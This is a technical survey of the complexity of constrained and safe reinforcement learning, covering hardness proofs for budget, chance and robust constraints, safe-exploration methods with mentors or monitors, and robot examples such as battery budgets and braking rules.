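For example, a robot is offered three jobs, one after another. The jobs are worth 4, 5 and 6 and use 3, 4 and 5 units of charge, respectively. The battery holds 8 units. The soft version of the constraint limits expected consumption to 8 units.

Linear programming solves every problem of this kind. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ and the policy chooses action $a$. The program is

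$$\max \sum_{t,s,a} r_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,s,a} c_t(s,a)\,x_t(s,a) \le B,$$

$$\sum_a x_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,x_t(s,a), \qquad x \ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The equations in the second line say that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. A solution gives a policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x_t(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')$. The program has $TSA$ unknowns, and each additional cost limit adds only one inequality.

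For the robot, let $p_i$ be the probability of doing job $i$. The program maximises $4p_1 + 5p_2 + 6p_3$ subject to $3p_1 + 4p_2 + 5p_3 \le 8$. The best policy always does the first two jobs and does the third with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 10.2. But one run in five needs 12 units of charge, and the battery holds only 8.

The program depends on randomisation. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that the problem becomes NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, as Feinberg proved in 2000. The hardness comes from Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. Let the states be the $n$ vertices and the actions the edges, and give a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 for every visit to the start, both discounted by $\gamma$. A deterministic policy that depends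 only on the current vertex either never returns to the start or returns every $k$ steps, which gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma^k)$. If the cost must be at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ and the reward at least that much, $k$ must equal $n$, so the route is a Hamiltonian cycle. A randomised policy can satisfy both limits by mixing shorter routes with longer ones.

### States that the system must never enter

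Hard constraints in robotics usually forbid certain states, such as positions inside the disc. For a finite MDP with a list of unsafe states, the following algorithm finds all the policies that never enter an unsafe state.

1. Let $K$ be the set of all states that are not on the list.
2. In each state of $K$, delete every action that leads outside $K$ with positive probability.
3. Remove from $K$ every state that has no actions left.
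4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $K$ stops changing.

Each round except the last removes at least one state, so there are at most $S + 1$ rounds, and each examines at most $S^2A$ transitions. No policy can guarantee safety from a removed state, because every action there might lead to an unsafe state or to one removed earlier. In the states that remain, every remaining action keeps the system in $K$. The final $K$ is therefore the largest set that avoids the unsafe states and is invariant, meaning that the controlled system never leaves it. The best safe policy is the best policy that uses only the remaining actions, and standard dynamic programming finds it in polynomial time.

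For example, suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at distance $d$ with speed $v$, which is at most 3. At each step it can change its speed by −1, 0 or 1, and then it moves $v$ cells. It crashes if $d$ reaches 0. The first round removes the state $(d, v) = (1, 2)$, because even braking moves the cart one cell, into the wall. The second round removes $(3, 3)$, because braking leads to $(1, 2)$ and the other actions lead to a crash. The state $(4, 3)$ remains, because the cart can brake through $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ and stop one cell from the wall.

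The algorithm uses only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. If the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, they could fail every time, so the algorithm removes every state in which the cart is moving. An engineer who accepts a small risk can limit the probability of a crash instead. According to *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), this limit becomes a limit on an expected cost if the state also includes some information about the past. In a finite MDP, one bit that records whether the system has ever been unsafe is enough. The cost is 1 when that bit changes and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of ever being unsafe, and the linear program applies.

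McMahan and Zhu (2024) point out in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that avoiding dangerous states altogether is also a special case of an expected-cost limit, with a budget of zero. A nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero on every run that has positive probability. So when the dangerous states are listed, the hard constraint is no more difficult than the soft one, and premise 2 is false.

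### A budget that the system may never exceed

McMahan and Zhu study a different hard constraint, which limits the total cost at every time on every run:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le B \;\text{ for all } t \le T\right] = 1.$$

The main example is a vehicle that must not run out of fuel, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. With this constraint, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only one state.

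The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem. Given $n$ items with values $v_i$ and weights $w_i$, the MDP has one state, two actions and $n$ steps. At step $i$, the action "take" gives reward $v_i$ and uses $w_i$ of the budget, and the action "leave" gives no reward and uses none of the budget. A deterministic policy selects a set of items, and it stays within the budget exactly when those items fit into the knapsack. A randomised policy cannot do better, since each of its possible runs must stay within the budget and its expected value is an average over those runs. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) had already used a similar reduction for agents whose actions need scarce resources.

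The robot with three jobs is an instance of this problem. Jobs 2 and 3 together need 9 units, which exceeds the budget of 8, so the best choice is jobs 1 and 3, which use exactly 8 units and are worth 10. The expected-cost policy gained its additional 0.2 by sometimes exceeding the budget. The hard optimum can also change abruptly when the budget changes slightly. If the budget falls to 7.9, the hard optimum drops from 10 to 9, whereas the value of the linear program falls only from 10.2 to 10.08.

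A good policy for this constraint has to remember its accumulated cost. In an example by McMahan and Zhu, the first step uses either none or all of the budget, each with probability ½, and the second step has an optional action that gives a reward $x$ but uses the whole budget. A policy that remembers the first cost can take this action when the budget is intact and earns $x/2$ on average, while a policy without this memory can never take it.

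Finding *any* policy that respects a single budget is easy. Let $m_t(s)$ be the smallest remaining budget that suffices from state $s$ at step $t$. With $m_{T+1} = 0$, one computes backwards

$$m_t(s) = \min_a \left[c_t(s,a) + \max\left(0, \max_{s'} m_{t+1}(s')\right)\right],$$

where $s'$ ranges over the possible next states. A suitable policy exists exactly when the value for the starting state is at most $B$.

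### Tracking what the system has spent

Even the best policy is easy to find if the costs are simple numbers. McMahan and Zhu replace each state $s$ with pairs, each made of $s$ and a possible total cost so far. A pair whose total exceeds the budget is an unsafe state, and the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP without a budget. For the robot, the possible totals after three jobs are 0, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8.

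The running time is proportional to the number of different cost totals. If each cost has $k$ bits, there are at most $T \cdot 2^{k+1}$ totals over $T$ steps, or 51,200 for 100 steps and 8-bit costs. The method therefore takes polynomial time if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. With costs of arbitrary precision, the number of totals can double at every step. When McMahan and Zhu drew costs at random between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. This dependence on precision matches the weak NP-hardness of the knapsack problem.

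### Two budgets and many budgets

With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by reduction from Partition, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose a robot has two batteries and must take the charge for each job entirely from one of them. If the jobs need 3, 4 and 5 units and each battery holds 6, the robot has enough charge in total, but no assignment works. If we add a job that needs 6 units and use batteries that hold 9, the robot can take 4 + 5 from one and 3 + 6 from the other. When each battery holds half the total charge needed, a feasible policy exists exactly when the jobs can be divided into two groups that need equal charge.

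Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within any given factor of the best one. Even an approximately optimal policy must be feasible, and finding a feasible policy solves Partition.

Partition is only weakly NP-hard, so tracking both totals still works when the costs are small whole numbers. If the number of budgets can grow, the problem is strongly NP-hard, by a reduction from 3SAT. The policy chooses a truth value for one variable at each step, and every clause has a budget of 2. Each false literal in a clause adds a cost of 1 against that clause's budget, so a policy stays within all the budgets exactly when every clause has at least one true literal. This MDP has one state and two actions, and all its costs are 0 or 1. Premise 2 is therefore correct here in a strong form, though the proof does not use quadratic constraints.

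### Slightly relaxed budgets

If the number of budgets is fixed, the problem becomes tractable when policies may exceed each budget slightly. McMahan and Zhu round every cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$, which reduces the number of possible cumulative costs. Any policy that stays within budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs, so the best policy for the rounded costs has at least the value of the true optimum. Its true total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the budget by at most $T\ell$.

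With $\ell = 2$, the robot's jobs appear to need 2, 4 and 4 units. The best choice is then jobs 2 and 3, which are worth 11 and appear to use 8 units but actually use 9. Setting $\ell = \varepsilon/T$ keeps the excess below $\varepsilon$. For $d$ budgets, the running time grows like $T^{4d+1}S^2A\,(c_{\max}/\varepsilon)^{2d}$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost. This is polynomial only if $d$ is fixed and $c_{\max}$ is not too large. A version that bounds the excess relative to the budget can handle larger costs if the budget is also large.

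Planning with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$ makes the constraint hard again, because the total then stays within $B$ even with the excess. The resulting policy is safe, but its value is only guaranteed to reach the optimum for the smaller budget, which may be much lower than the optimum for $B$. In tests on random knapsack instances with 10 to 50 steps, the safe and relaxed versions had similar values even in the worst of ten trials. The relaxed version solved instances with 100 steps in about two seconds.

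### An approximation that never exceeds the budget

McMahan's 2024 algorithm for a single constraint finds a policy that never exceeds the budget, though its reward may be slightly below optimal. The algorithm is an FPTAS for deterministic policies, and it covers budgets that must hold at all times, budgets that must hold at the end of every run, and limits on expected cost. Whether the expected-cost case could be approximated efficiently had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

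The algorithm reverses the problem by searching for the cheapest policy that earns at least a given amount. For the robot, the relevant numbers are these:

| Value demanded | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least charge needed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The highest demand that 8 units can meet is 10, which is the optimum.

In a general MDP, the algorithm attaches a value demand $v$ to each state. To meet it, the policy chooses an action $a$ and a new demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state $s'$. The reward now and the expected future demands must together cover the old demand:

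$$r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,v_{s'} \ge v.$$

Suppose an action leads to one of two sites with equal probability, gives no immediate reward, and has to meet a demand of 10. The policy may demand 10 at both sites, or 14 at the site where rewards are cheap and 6 at the other. For a budget that must hold at all times, the least cost of meeting the demand is

$$C_t(s,v) = \min_{a,\,(v_{s'})} \left[c_t(s,a) + \max\left(0, \max_{s'} C_{t+1}(s', v_{s'})\right)\right],$$

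where the minimum is over choices that satisfy the inequality above. At the end, a demand of zero or less costs nothing, and any positive demand has infinite cost. The optimal value is the largest $v$ with $C_1(s_0, v) \le B$ for the starting state $s_0$.

Control theorists call the computation of $C_t$ from $C_{t+1}$ a Bellman update. Here a single update can be as hard as a knapsack problem, because the number of ways to distribute demands over the next states grows exponentially with the number of those states. McMahan's approximate Bellman update goes through the next states one at a time and keeps only the sum of the demands so far, weighted by their probabilities. It rounds each sum down to a multiple of a small number $\delta$, which leaves few sums to consider.

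The demands can also take exponentially many values, so the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of $\delta$ too. Each step then loses at most about $(S+1)\delta$ of value, and with $\delta = \varepsilon/(T(S+1)+1)$ the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm never rounds the costs, and lowering the demands can only reduce a policy's cost, so the budget still holds exactly.

The running time is on the order of $T^7S^5A\,(r_{\max}/\varepsilon)^3$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. This bound is polynomial if $r_{\max}$ is polynomial, but for 10 steps and 100 states the factor $T^7S^5$ alone is $10^{17}$. A version for nonnegative rewards bounds the relative error, and its running time depends on the size of the rewards only through its logarithm.

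### Limits on the probability of overspending

A chance constraint allows the total cost to exceed the budget with probability at most $\delta$. If the robot may overspend in one run out of five, its best policy always does jobs 1 and 3 and does job 2 with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 11. Once a run is over budget, further spending does not affect the constraint, so the policy can do every job in that run.

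McMahan's FPTAS does not cover this constraint. Its recursion works only if a policy's cost can be computed from the costs of its continuations. The probability of later exceeding the budget also depends on the cost already accumulated, which is not included in the state or the value demand. Adding that total to the state would bring back the exponentially long list.

Finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single chance constraint, so no better recursion can solve the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Suppose a robot can pay for a safety check at each of $n$ stages, or skip it and accept some additional probability of an accident that counts as overspending. Let the run end at the first incident, with the probabilities chosen so that the accepted risks add up. The robot then faces a knapsack problem, because it must choose checks whose total price is within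 the budget while keeping the total risk from skipped checks to at most $\delta$.

Relaxing the limits makes the problem easier, as it does with several budgets. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy with at least the optimal value that exceeds $B + \varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta + \varepsilon$. The algorithm can also combine different kinds of constraints, such as a fuel limit at all times, a limit on average emissions and a limit on the probability of excessive wear. Its running time is exponential in the number of constraints, which McMahan proves is unavoidable in the sense that the relaxed problem is NP-hard when that number grows with the size of the MDP.

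*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that maximising the mean reward under a limit on its variance is also hard, NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. The variance of the total reward $W$ is $\mathbb{E}[W^2] - \mathbb{E}[W]^2$, and both expectations are linear in the probabilities $x_t(s,a)$ once the state includes the reward so far. The limit is then a nonconvex quadratic constraint with one negative square, the same form as in the theorem of Pardalos and Vavasis.

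### Uncertain transition probabilities

The linear program for expected costs assumes exact transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, the policy must perform well for every model in a given set. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard even with two possible models and no cost constraint. Its reduction from Partition resembles the one with two batteries. Each choice adds $w_t$ to the cost under one model and nothing under the other, so the worst-case cost is lowest when the two totals are equal. A policy with memory would avoid this difficulty, because the first outcome reveals which model is true.

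Robust MDPs are easier to solve when the worst case can vary independently for each state and action, because dynamic programming then works. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that, even with this independence, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies several limits on expected cost. Different costs can have different worst-case models, so a single recursion no longer represents them all.

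Kitamura and colleagues also correct earlier claims that projected subgradient descent always finds a nearly optimal policy. This method repeatedly adjusts the policy to reduce its worst-case cost. In their counterexample, which has three states, two actions and two models, it can stay near a policy with a cost of 0.505 even though another has a cost of 0.1. For general finite sets of models, a reduction from 3SAT shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy unless P = NP.

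### Limits after every history

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost from the start and still become dangerous later in some runs. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) therefore require the expected future cost after every history that can occur to stay below a threshold that depends on the current state.

In one example, the system starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has zero reward and zero cost. The cost threshold is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can never take the reward, because doing so would violate the threshold for runs that start in $s_1$. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the reward after $s_2$, for an expected discounted reward of $\gamma/2$.

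Restricting policies to a simpler form can make a good one harder to find. Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, and remains so if small violations are acceptable. For policies with memory, Gan and Mandal give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, if the cost may slightly exceed its thresholds. The algorithm starts with a grid of all possible pairs of future reward and future cost for each state, and repeatedly deletes pairs that no policy can approximately achieve. The resulting policy only has to store its current target pair, which summarises the relevant history.

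Hard constraints can also govern behavior over unlimited time. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with probability ½, and a robot must not press the button forever. If it stops after $N$ attempts, it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. No safe policy succeeds with probability 1, because the constraint applies even to the run in which every attempt fails. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) studies such constraints in games against an opponent and proves that deciding whether a controller with finite memory can reach a given probability of success is coNP-complete.

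The table below compares the main cases. "Easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and a dash marks a question that the results above do not settle.

| Constraint | Any feasible policy | Best policy | Nearly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, randomised policies | easy | easy | easy |
| Expected cost, deterministic policies, one limit | easy | NP-hard | easy |
| Never entering listed states | easy | easy | easy |
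| Probability of entering listed states, randomised policies | easy | easy | easy |
| One budget, never exceeded | easy | NP-hard | easy |
| Fixed number of budgets, at least two | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy if the budgets may be exceeded slightly |
| Growing number of budgets | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard even then |
| Probability of exceeding a budget | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy if both limits may be exceeded slightly |
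| Variance of the reward | – | NP-hard | – |
| Several expected costs, uncertain transitions | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Expected cost after every history, stationary policies | – | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Expected cost after every history, with memory | – | – | easy if the limits may be exceeded slightly |

### When the list of states is too long

All these running times are polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A TurtleBot in a four-by-four-metre room, mapped with one-centimetre cells and 360 headings, has 57.6 million states, which a computer can still list. Adding ten boxes, each of which can be in 100 places, raises this to about $6 \times 10^{27}$ states, even though a short description of the robot, the boxes and their rules of motion defines the whole MDP.

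For such compact descriptions, even avoiding unsafe states is hard. Suppose a robot sets $n$ switches one after another, and the final state is unsafe if the settings make any clause of a given 3SAT formula false. A safe policy exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The description is about as long as the formula, but the deletion algorithm would have to list $2^n$ settings of the switches. A hard budget is a milder case of the same problem, since a $k$-bit total can represent up to $2^k$ states.

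The problem is harder still when random events and the robot's actions alternately change the switches, with no limit on the number of steps. A safe policy has to withstand every sequence of random events, so the problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games of this kind can encode any computation that takes exponential time. Some of these computations provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so finding safe policies for compactly described MDPs takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, even if P = NP. The deletion algorithm solves the problem in exponential time.

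## Learning safely when the dynamics are unknown

The algorithms for finite decision processes take all the transition probabilities as input. A reinforcement learning program usually has to learn these probabilities by acting, so it may lack information that more computation can't supply.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot must leave a room by the left or the right door. In one possible world, a stairwell behind the left door destroys the robot, and in the other the stairwell is behind the right door. The robot can't tell which world it is in until it has gone through a door. If the learner chooses the left door with probability $p$, its chance of disaster is $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more. This holds for every learner without prior knowledge, even if P = NP. A planner that knew which world it was in would find the safe policy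 at once.

With $k$ such rooms in a row, there are $2^k$ possible worlds. Averaged over all of them, each choice is right half the time, whatever the robot saw in earlier rooms, so the average chance of survival is $2^{-k}$. In at least one world, the robot's chance of survival is therefore at most $2^{-k}$, or about one in a thousand for ten rooms.

If the robot is allowed to stay in the room, it can remain safe by doing so, but it never learns which door was harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward and the other to low reward, forever. The paper notes that most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error, for instance because someone periodically resets it.

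### Kinds of prior knowledge

Several kinds of prior knowledge remove the obstacle, and they support different guarantees.

| Prior knowledge | In the two-door example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy, such as a fallback controller | The robot knows one safe door | Certain safety while it follows that policy, none for anything new |
| A bound on how quickly danger changes from place to place | A reading at the door rules out a stairwell nearby | Safety near places already measured, with high probability if the readings are noisy |
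| A model of the dynamics | The robot has a map | Certain safety if the model is right |
| Offline data | The robot has records of earlier runs | A statistical limit on the risk of behaviour that the data cover |
| A mentor | The robot can ask | A chance of disaster close to the mentor's |

As an example of the second kind, suppose a robot must stay where a hazard reading is below 1, and the reading changes by at most 0.5 per metre. If the reading is 0.2 at one point, every point less than 1.6 metres away is safe. The robot can move towards the edge of this region and take another reading to extend it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this idea to deterministic MDPs with a known set of safe starting points. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. After a few measurements, it gives an estimate and a margin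 of error for every other point, and the learner visits only points that are safe even allowing for the margin.

Offline data alone cannot prove that a policy satisfies a hard constraint. If a policy causes an accident with probability $q$ per run, the probability of $n$ runs without an accident is $(1-q)^n$. After 1,000 accident-free runs, one can be 95 per cent confident that $q$ is below about 0.3 per cent, but one cannot conclude from any number of runs that $q$ is zero.

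Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor for help and tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks at only a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. However, the learner's extra risk and its rate of questions both approach zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

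The 2025 paper extends this to earning reward in MDPs with infinitely many states. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on the total reward lost in $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n = 10$, halving the bound on average loss per step takes $2^{22}$, or about four million, times as many steps, even with a mentor.

### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return to a home state. The learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible MDPs. It follows an exploration policy until a random recall time and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy reaches the home state with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the belief. A helicopter that explores this way can land safely with probability at least $\delta$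 whenever the operator ends the experiment.

The return policy must be the same for every MDP in the belief, because the learner doesn't know which one is real. If the way back is through the left door in half the MDPs and the right door in the others, a way back always exists, but the learner cannot rely on finding it.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved, by reduction from 3SAT, that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The agent leaves home for a state $S$, and the way back has one stage for each clause. At each stage, the agent chooses one of the clause's three literals and can continue only if that literal is true. The agent's belief gives every truth assignment to the $n$ variables the same probability. If the formula is satisfiable, some route home is open under at least one assignment, so the best chance of returning is at least $2^{-n}$. If the formula is unsatisfiable,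 the chance is zero.

The published construction also lets the agent wait at home, which is always safe, so it shows only that checking a given exploration policy is hard. Removing this option and recalling the agent after one step repairs the proof. The two cases differ in probability by only about $2^{-n}$, so the proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that is allowed to miss the target $\delta$ by a small amount.

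Moldovan and Abbeel replace the hard condition with a stricter one that linear programming can handle. They average the transition probabilities over the belief and subtract a penalty for each uncertain step. If $P$ is the uncertain transition probability and $p$ its average, the penalty is the size of

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

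For example, suppose a gate on the way home is permanently open with probability 0.8 and permanently locked otherwise. The true chance of returning is 0.8. In the averaged MDP every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that kept trying would seem certain to get through. The formula gives a penalty of 0.32 per attempt, and the value $v$ of trying satisfies

$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,$$

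so $v = 0.6$. The method overestimates the risk by a factor of two here. It is sound, because its estimate of the chance of returning is never too high, but it rejects some safe policies. One linear program finds the return policy and a second finds the exploration policy, and the learner repeats both after each observation.

In a simulation using terrain data from Mars, a rover explored an area of two square kilometres for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. With the constraint, the reduction was 7,680 at $\delta = 0.98$ and 35,975 at $\delta = 0.7$, so in this case the constraint also improved exploration. Planning took 1.6 seconds per step without the constraint and between 4.6 and 10.9 seconds with it.

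### A hard constraint at every step

A $\delta$-safe policy may still strand the robot. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires a safety cost to stay below a limit at every step, even during learning. The learner acts in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or the safety costs, but both are linear functions of $d$ known features.

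The algorithm estimates the safety costs from noisy measurements and adds a margin for uncertainty. Working backwards from the last step, it keeps an action only if this cautious estimate is within the limit for every possible next state and all those states are safe. This is the deletion algorithm for unsafe states, applied to estimated costs. As measurements accumulate, the margins shrink and more actions become available. The algorithm also adds bonuses to the estimated rewards of uncertain transitions, so that it explores within the safe region.

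The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The learner knows a safe way to act from the start, with a known safety cost for one transition at each step. Without this it could not be safe in the first episode.
- It knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are.
- The features of the available actions allow gradual changes from the known safe action towards any other. A throttle fits this assumption better than a switch does.
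- Similar safe actions have similar rewards and similar consequences.

With probability at least $1-p$, for any chosen $p$, the algorithm then satisfies the hard constraint at every step of every episode. The guarantee can fail because noise may make the estimates wrong. The total reward lost relative to the best safe policy grows like $dH^3\sqrt{dK}/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is roughly the margin by which the initial behaviour satisfies the limit. The average loss per episode therefore falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$. Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm must lose at least about $H/(24\Delta^2)$ if there are enough episodes, so learning is slow when the starting policy is close to the limit.

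These theorems are stated in terms of episodes and do not bound the running time. The backward pass processes every state, which is impractical when a short description defines an enormous number of states.

### Enough information but too little time

Some learning problems need few samples but a lot of computation. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane and Lovett, 2022) studies MDPs whose optimal value functions are linear in $d$ known features. A number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to learn a good policy, however many states there are. Yet no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP = RP, which would mean that such algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This hardness result holds even when transitions are deterministic and the number of actions is fixed.

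*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) derives a stronger, exponential lower bound from the randomised exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI has since announced that the exponential time hypothesis is false. If so, the randomised version is also false and the exponential bound loses its basis, but Kane and Lovett's earlier, weaker result would be unaffected because it assumes only that NP ≠ RP.

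*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* shows that learning can be NP-hard despite additional structure. The quantity $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. If $q^\pi$ is linear in known features for *every* policy, efficient algorithms exist for learners with a simulator. The paper assumes linearity only for a given set of policies, and proves that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in the set is NP-hard, even with a simulator.

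The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a tree of decisions. At each stage the learner sets one variable, and at the end it receives the fraction of clauses that are true. For the formula

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \neg x_3),$$

the tree has 15 states and the reward is 1 for six of the eight assignments and ½ for the other two. Each action has a feature vector that records how many clauses are already true and which ones remain undecided. The learner can therefore read off everything it needs from the features of the two possible first actions, before taking a single sample, and only the computation remains. The paper proves no sample bound for its setting in general, so Kane and Lovett's theorem is the clearer evidence that few samples do not imply fast computation.

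None of these results involves a safety constraint, so even unconstrained learning can be intractable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many learning algorithms are efficient only if their supervised-learning subroutine is efficient. With neural networks, this subroutine is gradient descent on a nonconvex function, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

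### Learning from images

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that map images directly to actions, and proved under stated assumptions that the system stays safe during training. Separate from the policy, an object detector locates the robot and the hazards, and a monitor uses their positions to check whether each action is safe. If it isn't, the system takes a random safe action instead.

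The monitor applies a rule that engineers write for the task and prove correct with a theorem prover. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed $v$, and the detector reports a gap $D$. The robot may accelerate at rate $a$ for the next $T$ seconds if it can still brake in time afterwards:

$$vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B} < D - \varepsilon.$$

Here $B$ is the braking rate and $\varepsilon$ allows for the detector's error. At 2 metres per second, with $B = 2$ and a decision every tenth of a second, accelerating at rate 1 requires a gap of more than 1.31 metres plus $\varepsilon$. Braking at once requires 1 metre plus $\varepsilon$.

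In four simulated tasks with simple graphics, the standard learning algorithm PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and the monitored version took none. The two earned similar rewards in three tasks, but in the fourth, adaptive cruise control, the monitored version earned 967 and PPO earned 529.

Hunt and colleagues also prove that monitoring does not prevent a learning algorithm from finding the best policy the monitor allows. In the monitored environment, choosing an unsafe action has the same effect as choosing a random safe one, so it cannot be better than the best safe action. But a cautious rule may exclude good policies, so *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends training and deploying policies with the most permissive safety filter available.

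The safety theorem assumes that the detector's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, that the model of how the robot and hazards move is correct, and that the robot starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available. The error bound is difficult to establish outside a simulation, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. The detector is a neural network, which they trained on synthetic images made from one picture of each object and one background. Proving the bound for every image a real camera might produce would be a far larger verification problem than those for collision-avoidance networks.

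The system learns to earn reward end-to-end, but its safety depends on an object detector, a dynamics model and a rule built for the task. It is therefore consistent with the 2024 claim by Yaremenko and colleagues, who used "end-to-end" for policies without such a hand-built safety argument. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, by Cai, Zhang and Wang, similarly separates a learner that seeks reward from a "guardian" that enforces the rules.

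### Provably Lifetime Safe RL

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) uses "end-to-end" to mean safety from learning through operation. Its method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), needs neither an object detector nor a model of the dynamics.

PLS first trains a neural network on recorded runs, so training causes no new accidents. The network takes in the history of the current run and two targets, one for the total reward and one for the total safety cost, and learns which actions led to such totals in the data. But the real totals can differ from the targets; in one task, a network of this kind had an average cost of about 45 when the target was 20.

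PLS therefore keeps the network fixed and searches for targets that give a high reward with a real expected cost of at most $b$. It starts with cautious targets known to be safe, runs the policy for 20 episodes and measures the average reward and cost. Gaussian processes then predict both quantities for other targets. PLS tries new targets only if a cautious upper estimate of their cost is within $b$. With 100 candidate pairs of targets and an allowed failure probability of $\Delta = 0.05$, this estimate is 4.0 standard deviations above the prediction in the first round and 5.0 in the tenth.

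The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, all the targets PLS tries have an expected cost within the limit. This is a soft constraint, so single runs may exceed the limit. The theorem also assumes a correct bound on how quickly the expected cost changes with the targets. Wachi and colleagues set this bound to zero in their experiments, which would be correct only if all targets had the same expected cost. The theorem therefore does not cover those experiments, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments can occur in practice.

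PLS nevertheless performed well in experiments. Wachi and colleagues compared it with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20. Only PLS kept its average cost within the limit in every task. The same kind of network with unadjusted targets exceeded the limit in two tasks. In one of these, PLS reduced the average cost from about 45 to 15, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a normalised scale. In a hopping task, adjusting the targets raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83 and kept the cost within the limit.

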